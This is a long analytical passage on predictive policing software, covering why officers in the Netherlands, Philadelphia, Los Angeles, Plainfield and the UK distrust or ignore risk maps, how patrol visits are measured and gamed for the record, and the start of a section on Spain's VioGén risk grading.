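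By then the intelligence officers trusted CAS less than their own searches of the police databases. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for labelling and sorting past crime reports. It made no predictions, but they could see how it produced its results. They based their advice on these results and at most used CAS to double-check it. They did not tell the managers which tools they had used, and the head of their department said managers should not be bothered with this. The managers looked at their phones during the explanations and usually followed the advice, which now fitted on one slide.

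Neither the intelligence officers nor the managers could see how the algorithm worked, and the managers did not want to. One manager assumed that people who knew about CAS had thought the recommendations through. The intelligence officers drew part of their authority from the algorithm, although they had largely stopped using it. They also knew the police files and had learned what kind of advice managers would act on.

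The intelligence officers' advice may have been better than the predictions it replaced. The study did not test this, and the police could not easily have done so, because managers did not know the predictions had been replaced. Managers still announced that they had placed a specialised team in an area "based on" the burglary predictions. An evaluation of CAS based on this station's burglary figures would therefore have partly measured the effect of the intelligence officers' spreadsheet. The study focused on one station, but Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings where intelligence officers from other stations came to agree that they needed to replace the predictions. The justice minister later told parliament that the operational value of CAS was unclear, and these substitutions may have been one of the reasons.

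### Directions, ranked lists and copied software

Police forces also differ in how firmly they tell officers to follow a prediction. Veale and colleagues heard about several approaches in 27 interviews in late 2016. They did not name the five countries involved, to protect the interviewees, but the United States was not one of them. They took notes instead of recording because public bodies often forbid recordings and people speak less freely when recorded. Most interviewees built or managed the systems, so their accounts of officers on patrol are second-hand.

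The former head of a national predictive policing strategy described how two groups responded to directions from software. Helicopter pilots were reluctant to use the system because they were used to deciding for themselves where to fly. Motorcycle police were sent to a series of high-risk areas, where they caught one offender after another, and they were delighted because catching offenders was why they had joined. This is one manager's account, but it suggests that officers do not object to directions as such.

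At a regional police department, software ranked victims by how vulnerable they were, and the department's ethics committee advised staff to work down the list in order. There is a good reason for this, since officers who can choose from the list may skip people they find difficult or unsympathetic. But a ranking doesn't show how close the scores are, so the tenth person may be in almost as much danger as the first. An officer may also know that the tenth person's former partner left prison this morning. The head of analytics told Veale and colleagues that professional judgement always overrides the system. To follow both principles, staff would need to know what justifies departing from the order and whether they have to record the reason.

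Both approaches depend on someone who can interpret the output, and such people are harder to provide in a new precinct than the software is. A developer on another project said that new precincts had to put a lot of effort into turning the maps into patrols. Some gave the job of checking the maps to someone who was "not quite qualified enough". The head of a national project said that its local intelligence officers read the local news and crime reports, so they might know that a building was no longer at high risk because the council had just had all its locks changed. A precinct without such a person would still send a patrol to the building.

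Egbert and Leese found little agreement among German and Swiss forces about what an analyst who checks alerts needs to know. Forces that used Precobs typically chose existing staff and sent them on a two-day course run by the manufacturer. Two days may be enough to learn the software, but an analyst would already need to know about burglary to judge cases like the empty flat and the stolen bicycles.

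### What to do on arrival

After these steps, the patrol officer knows where to go and roughly when, but often not what to do there. A square on the CAS map looked the same whatever the reason for the prediction, but a Dutch intelligence officer told Waardenburg that the reason affected what police should do. If CAS had marked an area because many crimes had happened there, police could drive around to deter more, but if it was because the residents were wealthy, police should warn them and get them to improve their locks.

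Some Precobs memos included recommendations, mainly about how to patrol, such as whether officers should wear uniform, when to go and whether to stop vehicles. Most patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that they did much the same in a marked area as anywhere else, with a little more attention. They drove more slowly and took the side streets. One turned the radio down and opened the car window to listen, and another sometimes got out and walked around for 15 minutes. In one force, officers had postcards to put through the letterbox of any home with a window left open.

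A map can also affect what officers pay attention to. *Digitizing crime* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an early paper from the Dutch study, reports that officers had begun driving through areas marked for burglary to look for front doors with bad locks, where before they would have stopped to talk to the families living there. The paper connects this to the data in CAS, which covered things like buildings, population figures and past crimes, but not which teenager had started following an older brother into crime. These findings are preliminary, and the paper does not count how often officers did either. Checking locks is a sensible response to a burglary warning, but officers used to learn things from those conversations that were in no database. If officers stop having them, the force will have less information to add to the next map.

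The handout also does not tell officers whom to look for. Officers told Egbert and Leese that they watched for people who did not seem to fit the neighbourhood, and some mentioned cars with Eastern European number plates. They would have done this without an alert, so the map's effect is hard to separate from ordinary patrol habits. Egbert and Leese think that telling officers an area is risky can make them more suspicious of the people in it. An alert gave officers no extra powers, and one interviewee stressed that police were "not allowed to check anyone and everything" in a marked area. Precobs does not use nationality to issue alerts. If an officer stops a driver because of the car's number plate, the officer has added that criterion on the street, and neither the analyst nor the planner will see it.

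## Why officers distrust or ignore the output

Police officers give many reasons for ignoring risk maps and scores. Some concern the quality of the output, which better software might improve. Others concern the other demands of the job, since an officer with ten people waiting for a police car might ignore even a perfectly accurate map.

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who rode with officers or interviewed them. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) draws on just over 100 eight-hour shifts that observers spent in patrol cars during the Philadelphia experiment. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, including interviews with and observations of 75 people. *The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) draws on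 interviews with 40 members of four large UK police organisations that were developing or trying out predictive software. *Beyond Use-Cases* (Kearney, Hron and colleagues, 2024) reports what 40 Police Scotland staff hoped and feared from data tools over the next five to ten years, and hardly any of them wanted predictive maps or risk assessments.

These studies explain why officers distrust predictions, but they can't show how many do. In Philadelphia, some middle-ranking and senior officers were tired of taking part in research, so some of the irritation may have been with the experiment itself. Setting also affects what officers tell researchers. In Los Angeles, sworn officers were more likely than civilian analysts to stop talking in formal interviews, according to LSE Impact Blog's *Book Review* (2020) of Brayne's later book.

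### Predictions that seem obvious

Most patrol officers in Los Angeles told Brayne some version of "I already know where the crime's at" when predictive policing came up. UK police said much the same to Sandhu and Fussey. The head of a digital policing unit complained of predictions that shop theft would be concentrated in shopping centres. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence reacted with "well no shit, we knew that", because it pointed to people and places she already expected from their recent history.

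Officers who say the software gives them nothing new are largely right. PredPol works from past crime reports, so the officers who took those reports will recognise many of the squares it marks on the map. Members of one UK intelligence unit said the technology could only repeat information they had already given it.

Recognising a square already marked on a map is easier than choosing it from a blank one. In a fair test, officers would mark their own squares before seeing the software's, and researchers would then compare both sets with the crimes that followed. Even if the two sets matched, that would not prove much, because officers learn an area partly by patrolling it and writing up what they find, and the software learns from the same reports. Both could miss the same street.

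### The wrong place or the wrong hour

Officers in Philadelphia also complained that the predictions were wrong. One said the map had marked a cell but dropped it two days later, and that somebody was then killed there. Another cell had appeared only after a robbery. Two officers on an evening shift were puzzled that the map marked roughly the same cells night after night although nothing happened in them. They also said that a recent homicide had happened a block outside a marked cell, and that the marked cells had not changed in the days since.

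Some of these complaints are weaker than they sound. Most nights are quiet even when the forecast is correct, so three quiet nights in a row are hardly evidence against it. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers in a marked cell came across a crime of the predicted type in progress. They also did not check the officers' memory of repeated cells against the software's maps.

The complaint about the homicide is stronger. The officers expected a revenge shooting, and Ratcliffe and colleagues note that these do happen in nearby blocks soon after a first attack. The software made some allowance for repeat crimes near recent ones, but it could not account for whom the victim's friends blamed, which a patrol officer might know.

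Other officers thought prediction was impossible in principle. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Another pointed out a man petting a watering can and asked how anyone expected to predict the next burglary. These officers misunderstood the software, which estimates how often burglaries happen on one street compared with another. That estimate does not require an explanation of any one person's behavior.

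An officer can combine the two complaints to dismiss every prediction, reasoning that the map adds nothing when it marks a familiar square and must be mistaken when it marks an unfamiliar one. An officer who reasons this way will never go somewhere because the map marked it. Experiments have tested for a similar habit called selective adherence, in which people follow advice that matches what they already believe and discard the rest.

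### Plainfield's unused predictions

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for predictions from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica, but hardly used them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compares 23,631 of these predictions, made between 25 February and 18 December 2018, with the crimes reported to Plainfield's police. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate of less than half a per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and serious assaults, and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

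The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the marked box during the predicted shift. The journalists made the boxes slightly larger than the company's, which favoured the software. They left out boxes that officers had visited, because a visit might have prevented a crime, but including them made no significant difference.

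The success rate was bound to be very low, because the software made about 80 predictions a day and Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in the whole period, or little more than one a day. Even if every crime had fallen in a different predicted box, only about 1.4 per cent of the predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes that the software predicted is a better measure of how well it worked. It predicted 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent, which The Markup judged slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

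The low success rate matters to patrol officers whatever its cause. An officer who visited the boxes would have found the predicted crime in fewer than one in 200 of them. Each prediction also covered a shift of more than 11 hours, which gave officers little help with timing.

Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. Police records show visits to 129 of the 23,760 boxes, which the officials said were coincidental, since officers regularly drive all over a small city. The first year's subscription cost $20,500 and an extension cost $15,500. Guarino thought the money could have gone to the department's mentoring programme for children.

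Sergeant Larry Brown, who retired from the Plainfield police in 2018, gave a very different account. The company's website quoted him describing a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and saying, "I train our 100+ officers on how to patrol PredPol boxes". Guarino did not know of the robbery. Brown may well have trained the officers, but the visit records suggest that few of them followed his training.

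The Markup's figures support the decision to drop the software, but they do not show that officers ignored it because it was inaccurate. Officers hardly tried it, and would probably have missed the benefits of a good map too. The company had doubts about using the software in places like Plainfield. When police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice Plainfield's size, passed on their officers' concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective where there was little crime.

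### Reasons that officers cannot see

Officers in Philadelphia could not see which data or calculations produced the marked cells. One told the researchers to ask street officers which cells to mark.

When officers can't see how a tool works, they may also suspect a hidden motive. An officer in Scotland told Kearney and colleagues about a "mysterious calculator" that the force had used to set staffing levels. Local police supplied figures, and the formula returned the exact number of officers each subdivision should have. The officer said the result made sense as arithmetic but not in practice. Even the divisional commander did not know how the formula worked, and the officer suspected that this was deliberate, because commanders who understood it would have fought it. This is one person's account, and the formula may have been reasonable, but nobody who doubted it could check it.

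Officers may be unable to see the reasons for an output because the method is secret, because it is too complex to follow, or because nobody has shown them the explanation. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is often a commercial decision. Sandhu and Fussey think that in UK policing, secrecy makes tools hard to explain more often than complexity does, since many of the tools are fairly simple. A force can address this by requiring in the contract that its own staff and outside testers be allowed to examine the software. With the Scottish calculator, managers could have just shown commanders the formula.

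Publishing how a tool works does little to make a complex tool easier to understand. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic software, distinguishes black boxes caused by trade secrets from those caused by complicated calculations. A force considering a tool as complex as Durham's HART could choose a simpler model instead, or tell officers how often each risk grade has turned out to be right. Those figures would help officers decide how far to trust the grades in general, but wouldn't explain why a particular person was rated high risk.

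A missing explanation is the easiest of these problems to fix. One line of explanation on the Los Angeles printouts would have let an officer who knew about the recent burglaries judge whether more were likely.

Staff in Scotland disagreed about how much to tell officers about a tool's design. Some thought it better to limit this information and show officers how the tool makes their work easier, while officers complained that they were told too little. Hiding the design might persuade more officers to use a tool, but it would make them less able to notice its mistakes.

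Better explanations would not win over everyone. Philadelphia's police generally accepted ordinary crime maps, which used the same data as the predictions. One supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's maps to see "where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted these maps because they showed past crimes and left the interpretation to the officers, or because the maps did not require them to change how they worked. If the second explanation is right, part of the complaint about opaque predictions was an objection to being ordered to go and stay in the predicted areas.

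### Doubts about the data

Officers write police records, so they know the records are unreliable. Several of the UK interviewees were especially worried about bias. One said that police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a prediction based on those searches would point to young black men again. Another worried that patrols feed back into the predictions, so that "hotspots get hotter".

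The worry is well founded for stop-and-search data, which mostly reflect officers' own choices, but less so for burglary reports. PredPol does not use stop-and-search records. Even so, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that PredPol's maps marked areas with fewer White residents more often, though this alone does not show whether the predictions were wrong.

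Many of the officers Sandhu and Fussey interviewed wanted to deal with bias by leaving the final decision to officers, who could then discard a prediction they knew rested on bad records. But the biased search records came from officers' own decisions, so more discretion could bring back the problem the software was supposed to solve.

Interviewees in Scotland talked more about careless records than biased ones. Leaders and data staff told Kearney and colleagues that many officers treat data entry as a box-ticking exercise. Officers and data staff pointed to the workload, which forces officers to hurry from one task to the next. One officer said police might once have sat with "Miss Brown" for two or three hours about her stolen bin, and she would have told them everything, but now they tick some boxes and leave.

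Officers also had reason to think that nobody cared whether the data were right. One described a national form with a misleading section that led officers to answer the wrong question. Staff had reported the fault several times, but the form stayed the same. An officer who has seen this happen has little reason to fill in the next form carefully or to trust the output based on it. Careless answers then make the output less reliable, which gives officers more reason to distrust it.

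One senior officer got colleagues interested in the records by telling them that people with dementia are more likely to go missing, and that details entered now could help a search later. That gives them a reason to fill in the form well, which they may not have when the details go into a crime forecast for another shift.

### Calls and colleagues

In Philadelphia, the officers angriest about the predictions often resented missing calls elsewhere. Those in the assigned cars did not have to answer radio calls outside their cells. They could leave to help a colleague who asked for backup, but they did not clearly understand this early in the experiment. One observer watched two officers grow angrier with each call they thought they could not attend, cursing the project and the waste of their time.

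The department had not provided extra cars for the experiment, so every car in a marked cell left one fewer for everyone else. A supervisor who was struggling to find a crew said that senior officers had promised cars and overtime but delivered neither. One officer who got into a car with ten jobs outstanding asked sarcastically whether anyone really thought the grid would be patrolled.

The officer has to choose between helping a caller now and keeping a small chance of preventing a crime that may never happen. Colleagues will notice if the caller waits, but not if the officer misses a chance to prevent a crime. More accurate predictions would not have removed this conflict. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest larger cells, which would contain more crime and might make the assignment feel less pointless. Extra cars and a clear rule about backup would have addressed officers' objection more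 directly.

Still, answering calls may not always have been the better use of an officer's time. With so little crime in the cells, officers could talk to residents and deal with minor problems. Some of this work was welcome, though perhaps not all of it. In one quiet cell, an officer told a group of children playing in a dark street that they were out past curfew, and the smallest protested that it was Friday night. The observer thought the children were at risk from cars and possibly from gunfire, but noted that some people might call the officer's intervention harassment.

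### Skill and surveillance

Officers may also dislike predictions because they feel that managers are trying to replace their skill. Brayne suggests that this feeling is behind some officers' claims that they already know where crime happens. If officers can get patrol locations from a printout, their years of experience on the same streets matter less. A British domestic violence specialist said it was disrespectful to suggest that a machine could replace such expertise.

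The managers' plans gave officers some grounds for this fear. A chief inspector who was helping to develop predictive software told Sandhu and Fussey that he looked forward to the "uberization of policing". An app would direct officers to a hotspot, as Uber's app directs drivers to passengers, and give them a task such as a 20-minute foot patrol. He and a software developer expected officers to resist, so they planned to award points for following the instructions, publish the scores and have senior officers praise the highest scorers. Some officers who had heard about the scheme said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, though the researchers did not observe them doing this.

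Software that suggests where to go can also record whether the officer went. An officer who expects a supervisor to use that record as evidence of laziness has a practical reason to dislike the map, however good it is. In Los Angeles, every patrol car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the department left the devices off because the police union objected. Officers instead typed in their own locations and reported how many minutes they spent in the predicted boxes.

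Open criticism could be risky too. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an article about Brayne's book, says that police were frank about their doubts when managers were out of the room. One group bought their captain a Ouija board to mock his faith in algorithms. Another captain called predictions about individuals "a civil liberties nightmare" and said he would never use them, but his division adopted them after he left.

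Officers in Scotland worried about being blamed for a computer's mistake. One asked who would have to explain the mistake in court, and said that in their experience it was very hard to hold a tool's developers accountable. This worry could lead an officer to ignore the output, to keep the decision in their own hands, or to follow it, which may look safer if managers are likely to ask why the officer disregarded it.

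### How good officers' own judgement is

Officers' distrust of the software is easier to defend if their own judgement is better, but a Los Angeles captain was not convinced that it was. When officers told him they had worked in an area for ten years and knew there was always crime at a certain junction, he asked, "why is there still crime there if you're so knowledgeable?" His question was not quite fair, since knowing where crime happens isn't enough to stop it. But experience does not guarantee good choices. The British chief inspector said officers like to drive on fast main roads towards city centres, and so miss the hotspots on side streets.

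People also see patterns in chance events. A supervisor in Los Angeles told Brayne that a cluster used to mean 10 or 12 crimes, but now that crime was low, people reacted to three or four. Suppose a city has 50 neighbourhoods that each average one burglary a week, and the burglaries are independent. The chance that a given neighbourhood has four or more in a week is about 1.9 per cent, so in a typical week roughly one of the 50 will. An officer who sends patrols there every time will often be reacting to chance. Software can make the same mistake, but its designers can test how much weight to give a recent crime.

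In the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, the software predicted twice as much crime as human crime analysts did, according to City Journal's *Big Data on the Beat*. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* points out that several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. The trial compared the software with analysts who worked with crime maps, so it does not settle whether PredPol would predict crime better than an officer who knows the area.

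A map that only matches local knowledge can still be useful. One British inspector said he did not need an algorithm because he could study past crime trends and make his own predictions. Doing that for every district before every shift would take an analyst a lot of time, and the software does it automatically. The map would also give a new officer, or one borrowed from another district, a rough version of what the district's regular officers know. Plainfield got so little for its money because these benefits depend on someone using the map.

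Some officers in Philadelphia said the predictions had added to their knowledge. One had worked in her district for many years and was surprised by how many streets in the marked cells she had never patrolled. Others said repeated visits let them talk to residents far more than usual and pick up information about crimes. These benefits may have come from spending unhurried time in a small area, in which case cells placed at random might have worked as well.

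A sergeant in Los Angeles made better use of the prediction itself. Driving back from the station with Brayne, he noticed a PredPol box in an area he did not think of as high-crime. The location seemed odd, so he went to see what was going on there.

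## Patrols that go to the marked area to record a visit

The Los Angeles sergeant who went to look at an odd PredPol box was curious about the prediction. But the department's records would have shown his visit only as a number of minutes, just like a visit by an officer who stopped in the same box to eat lunch. If a police force judges officers by those minutes, both visits count equally, even though eating lunch takes less effort.

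### How the count becomes the task

The British chief inspector who planned the "uberization of policing" told Sandhu and Fussey in October 2017 that senior officers had "always had a problem getting police officers to be where we need them". Managers with this reasonable worry want proof that officers went to the marked cell, so they ask for a visit of a certain length.

In England, visits are often meant to last 15 minutes, a figure with some basis in research. College of Policing's *Do visits or time spent in hot spots matter most* cites a 1995 study by Christopher Koper, which suggests that police need to stay for about ten minutes for the deterrent effect to last after they leave. To check the visits, the force draws a geo-fence, a boundary on a digital map, around the marked area, and software adds up the time each officer's radio or car spends inside it.

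Each step is reasonable, but the officer's job changes from preventing burglaries to spending 15 minutes in the marked area. The manager set that target to reduce burglaries but can see only how long the officer stayed. An officer can therefore meet the target by sitting in the car for 15 minutes, and would miss it by leaving after eight to help somebody two streets away.

Preventive patrols are especially prone to becoming visits made for the record, because successful prevention leaves nothing to see. *Introducing Predictive Policing Technologies (PPT)* (Watt, Boak and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week trial in an inner-city part of West Yorkshire, where officers received maps on their phones of streets at higher risk of burglary. A sergeant said that when officers wander around and nothing happens, "it's hard for people to see that they are doing a good job". A count of minutes spent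 in the area gives officers something to show for a quiet hour. By the end of the trial, one sergeant said that using the maps had "become part of daily business". That could mean that officers found the maps useful, or that they had got used to opening them and carrying on as before.

First-hand accounts of mechanical compliance are scarce because officers have little to gain from admitting to it. The closest account comes from the UK officers Sandhu and Fussey interviewed in 2017 and 2019, who said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey call this approach "tokenistic" but paraphrase the officers instead of quoting them. Under the chief inspector's points scheme, an officer might score one point for arriving at a hotspot and another for a task, such as checking in with a shop that had a history of robberies. The second point is harder to earn without doing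 anything useful, although a brief look into the shop would probably be enough.

One officer in the Philadelphia experiment of 2015 and 2016 told Ratcliffe and colleagues, "We hate the prediction project," adding that with enough staff and cars "it wouldn't be so bad". The officer did not admit to doing the assignment badly, but someone who hates an assignment and has to stay in the marked area anyway has a reason to do the minimum.

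### What Los Angeles counted as a visit

In August 2018 the civilian Los Angeles Police Commission asked its inspector general, Mark Smith, to examine several data-driven programmes, including PredPol. His office's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) explains that patrol officers received "missions" to go to a PredPol box and be seen there when not busy with radio calls. By then the department was using the software only for thefts of and from vehicles.

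The department had three ways of measuring dosage in the boxes. PredPol's software calculated it from location devices in the cars. A second system, made by the data company Palantir, combined the location data with status codes that officers typed in. Officers could also log their time through the dispatch system, by entering one status when they reached a box and another when they left. If an officer forgot the second entry, the system kept counting minutes after the officer drove away.

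These methods gave very different results. For 2018, Palantir's system showed 3,877 hours in the boxes of the Devonshire area, while PredPol's showed 901. In the Harbor area, Palantir's system showed 9 hours and PredPol's showed 373. The department could not have made the figures match by raising or lowering all of one system's figures, since each system gave the higher figure in one of the two areas.

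The inspector general also looked at individual visits, using January 2019 data from the cars' location devices, which logged 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes that month.

| Length of visit | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
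| More than an hour | 195 | 1% |

The visits totalled about 1,293 hours, an average of just over three minutes each, but few were close to that length. Nearly three-quarters lasted a minute or less, and these made up at most about 14 per cent of the total time. Only about one visit in 18 reached Koper's ten minutes, but those visits made up nearly half of the total time, and possibly more.

Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, but the officers' activity logs showed them answering calls or doing other work in the surrounding area during that time. The inspector general could not explain the discrepancy. The box with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained a police building, as did the box with the second-highest total time. Time an officer spent parked at the station could therefore be recorded as time spent preventing car theft.

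Most of the short visits were probably cars driving through or past on their way somewhere else. The figures show how much dosage a department can record without any officer deciding to respond to a prediction. They don't prove that officers were trying to inflate their visit counts, and the inspector general's review mentions no required number of visits or minutes. If Los Angeles had set a target for visits, officers could have met much of it by driving their usual routes.

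The same problem affected the department's LASER zones, which analysts, not software, drew around places with a lot of gun crime. Cars spent 138,498 hours in these zones in 2018, but 51 per cent of that time came from cars that were not in service. The department counted them, reasoning that even an empty police car can deter crime, which is plausible for a car left on a shopping street. But three of the zones included a police building, and cars parked at those buildings may have accounted for up to a third of the year's total hours.

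Written entries could be as uninformative as recorded minutes of patrol time. LASER also had a list of people whom the police considered chronic offenders, and the officers assigned to them were supposed to report every two weeks on what they had done. In the database, 79 entries seemed to use stock wording to say that officers had tried and failed to find the person. The officers may have looked, but a supervisor could not have told that from the entries.

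### Why the review could not establish an effect on crime

Palantir's dashboard made PredPol look successful. It showed that time spent in the boxes rose by 41 per cent between 2017 and 2018, from 19,978 hours to 28,264, while vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent.

After finding that the two systems disagreed, the inspector general did not compare dosage and crime by area or by quarter, because nobody could be sure of the hours. Part of the rise in recorded hours might have come from officers logging in more often or forgetting to log out.

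Even accurate records of patrol hours would not have shown whether the patrols reduced vehicle crime, because it can fall for many reasons and citywide totals can't show what would have happened without them. The earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles had addressed that question, but it covered three areas for a limited time and could not show how much PredPol helped the department in everyday use. The inspector general recommended reconciling the two sets of data, keeping police buildings out of the boxes and seeking independent evaluations.

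### Tracked patrols in England and Wales

Hotspot patrols in England and Wales mostly rely on maps of past crime instead of forecasts, but the officer's task is much the same as with a forecast: go to the marked place, stay for a while and be seen. Forces have tracked these patrols, which provides some evidence of what officers do when they know their visits are being counted.

*Frequency Vs. Length of Hot Spots Patrols* (Williams and Coupe, 2017) describes a 2015 trial in Birmingham that tracked officers' radios in seven hot spots, each 150 metres square, about the size of a PredPol box. The trial compared days with three 15-minute visits to days with nine five-minute visits, to see whether the difference mattered. Both schedules add up to 45 minutes, so a manager who saw only the daily total could not tell which one officers had followed.

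Williams and Coupe counted time in both officer-minutes and patrol-minutes. If two officers walk through a hot spot together for 15 minutes, they add 30 officer-minutes but only 15 patrol-minutes. A force that sets its target in officer-minutes can therefore meet it by sending officers in pairs, even though the street then has police on it for half as long as it would with single-officer patrols.

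According to the College of Policing, officers in the Birmingham trial saw their own patrol data and had to account for the number of patrols they made. The trial also recorded what officers did on patrol. In a thesis on the trial, Williams tried to find out which activities were common and whether they mattered as much as being visible. The analysis covered more than 2,000 patrols, which shows that a force can collect this information on a useful scale.

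Tracking seems to get more officers to the right place. The College of Policing's *Using mapping technology to improve briefings about hotspot patrols* describes a trial in Cumbria in which officers who knew that their radios were being monitored were more likely to go to their assigned area than officers who did not know. But compliance was low overall, and the quality of the briefing made a large difference. This suggests that forces should work on the briefing as well as the tracking. An officer who knows why the patrol matters has a reason to go besides being monitored, and probably a better idea of what to do on arrival.

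Patrols in Leicestershire varied in length and often fell short of the recommended 15 minutes, according to Nottingham Trent University's *Leic Hot Spots Evaluation*. Crime fell in the 12 hours after a patrol and then returned to its previous level. Over the whole study, the crimes examined fell by 4.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Because so many visits were short, it is hard to know whether full-length ones would have reduced crime more. The evaluation also reports a recognition that active engagement matters more than visibility alone, though officers can meet a 15-minute target just by being visible.

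National programmes count patrols on a much larger scale. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (2025) evaluates Grip and a related scheme, which funded extra patrols and work on the causes of violence in the 20 forces with the most serious violence. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, reports that just over £26 million paid for 92,126 extra patrols that year.

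That number is hard to interpret because the amount of policing in a patrol varies. Nottinghamshire accounted for 2,751 of the patrols, in about 17 hot spots at a time. If the patrols ran all year, officers visited each hot spot about 3.1 times a week, which met their target of three. But a patrol could last from one hour to eight, so the total was between 2,751 and about 22,000 hours. The hot spots were ordinary police beats averaging about 2.3 square kilometres, some 100 times the size of Birmingham's, so a resident could easily have missed every patrol.

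*Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away* (Bland, Leggetter and colleagues, 2021) tested 15-minute foot patrols in areas of Bedfordshire that averaged two kilometres by two. At an ordinary walking pace, a pair of officers would cover little more than a kilometre, so where they chose to walk must have mattered a great deal. The officers were working overtime, so they would not have had to choose between the patrol and waiting calls, the choice that made officers in Philadelphia so angry. They carried handheld trackers, and the researchers also counted the arrests that officers made on their own initiative. Arrests are easy to count, but they would be a poor target for patrols meant to prevent crime.

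Police trackers may also miss some of the people on patrol. The Home Office's *ASB hotspot response pilot evaluation* (2025) covers a scheme against antisocial behaviour in ten force areas. Council wardens and other uniformed staff could patrol as well as police. A count based on police radios would leave out these other staff, so a street that a warden had just walked down would appear unpatrolled.

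### Two officers and the same 15 minutes

Suppose two officers visit the same predicted cell on different evenings. The software has marked it for burglary because of a break-in there three nights ago, and the force wants each visit to last 15 minutes.

Suppose two officers are each sent to a marked street where a house has been burgled. The first parks at the end of the street, finishes the paperwork from an earlier job and drives off when the time is up. The second knocks at the burgled house and then next door. The neighbour says that someone tried her back door the same night, but she didn't report it because nothing was missing. Both houses back onto an unlit alley, and the gate to the alley has a broken lock. The officer advises her to get the lock fixed and promises to tell the council about the lighting.

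The force's records show two radios inside the geo-fence for 15 minutes each. They do not show:

- what either officer did, or whether anyone outside noticed that the police were there
- the attempted break-in next door, which never reached the crime records and so cannot affect the next prediction
- the broken lock and the dark alley, which will still be there when the software stops marking the cell
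- whether either officer thought the prediction made sense
- which calls went unanswered in the meantime
- how the residents felt about the visit

The first officer may still have deterred a burglar who saw the police car. The second officer was indoors for much of the visit and harder to see from the street. A supervisor can't tell from the records which visit prevented more crime, and would be guessing if they treated the two as equal.

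The less useful visit can even count for more. The second officer might have logged only seven minutes and missed the target if the neighbour had lived just outside the cell. If the force tracked cars instead of radios, and the officer had parked round the corner and walked, the record would show no visit.

What officers do on real patrols can be harder to judge. One evening in Philadelphia, an observer watched an officer go into a shop in a predicted cell to sign a security log, an older way of proving that police had visited. Outside, a woman was asking people for money. The officers wrote down her identity card details, told her to move on and chatted with her for a couple of minutes. The visit may have pleased the shopkeeper, though probably not the woman, and a tracker would have recorded only the time.

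### Why police forces still need the count

Trackers are still worth keeping despite these problems. The German and Swiss forces that used Precobs could not track their cars, so they could not tell a failed prediction from a patrol that never came. Such a force could abandon a sound prediction because nobody acted on it, or keep paying for patrols that don't work.

To check the software's accuracy, a force also needs to know which boxes officers did not visit. The Markup could look separately at unvisited boxes in Plainfield only because the police had records of visits.

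Visit counts can also protect the public. The inspector general could see from the Los Angeles data that a few boxes had received a great many visits, and that the busiest were mostly commercial areas or police buildings. Without such data, residents who complained that police were always on their street would have had only their own accounts to support them. Officers can use the data too, to show a manager that they had no time for the marked cells because they spent the evening answering calls.

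### Records that would serve both purposes

A police force needs an automatic record of the time officers spend in marked areas and a short account of what happened there. Where possible, the time should come from the officer's own radio, so that it includes foot patrols and leaves out empty cars. The force should keep police buildings out of the marked areas and separately record time spent driving through, answering calls, and visiting because of the map. Los Angeles had some of this information in its status codes, but officers had to remember to change them.

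Officers could write a one-line account at the end of the visit, such as "spoke to two residents, unreported attempt at number 14, alley gate broken". "Nothing to do here" and "called away" should be acceptable entries. If officers think these entries will get them into trouble, they will write something else, and the force will lose the information it most needs about bad predictions and overstretched shifts.

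Officers can fill in this line mechanically, just as they can sit in a parked car to record a visit. A drop-down menu would make that easier, because an officer could select "community engagement" with one click whether or not it happened. The force would therefore need to check a sample of the entries. In Philadelphia, observers rode along on randomly chosen shifts and noted what officers were doing in each 15-minute period. This is too expensive to do every day, but observing a few dozen shifts a year would show whether the one-line accounts reflected what officers did on patrol.

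Someone also has to use what officers write. Watt and colleagues report that officers in the West Yorkshire trial discussed how well the maps were working in 16 meetings at the start of shifts. Officers pointed out marked locations that had no likely targets for burglars, and the developers adjusted how the software drew the maps. An officer who sees a remark change the map has a reason to make the next one accurate. If the force uses the records only to rank officers by minutes spent in marked areas, officers will probably focus on logging minutes.

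## Scores and flags on people that officers accept without judging

An officer can accept a person's grade by leaving it unchanged on the screen, whereas even minimal compliance with a risk map means driving to the marked square and parking there.

The best-documented example is VioGén, the Spanish system for cases of violence by partners and former partners, which covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. It held 102,937 active cases at the end of May 2026, according to the tables in the Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026).

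### How VioGén computes a grade

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, describes a version with 35 questions, including whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the past six months, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave.

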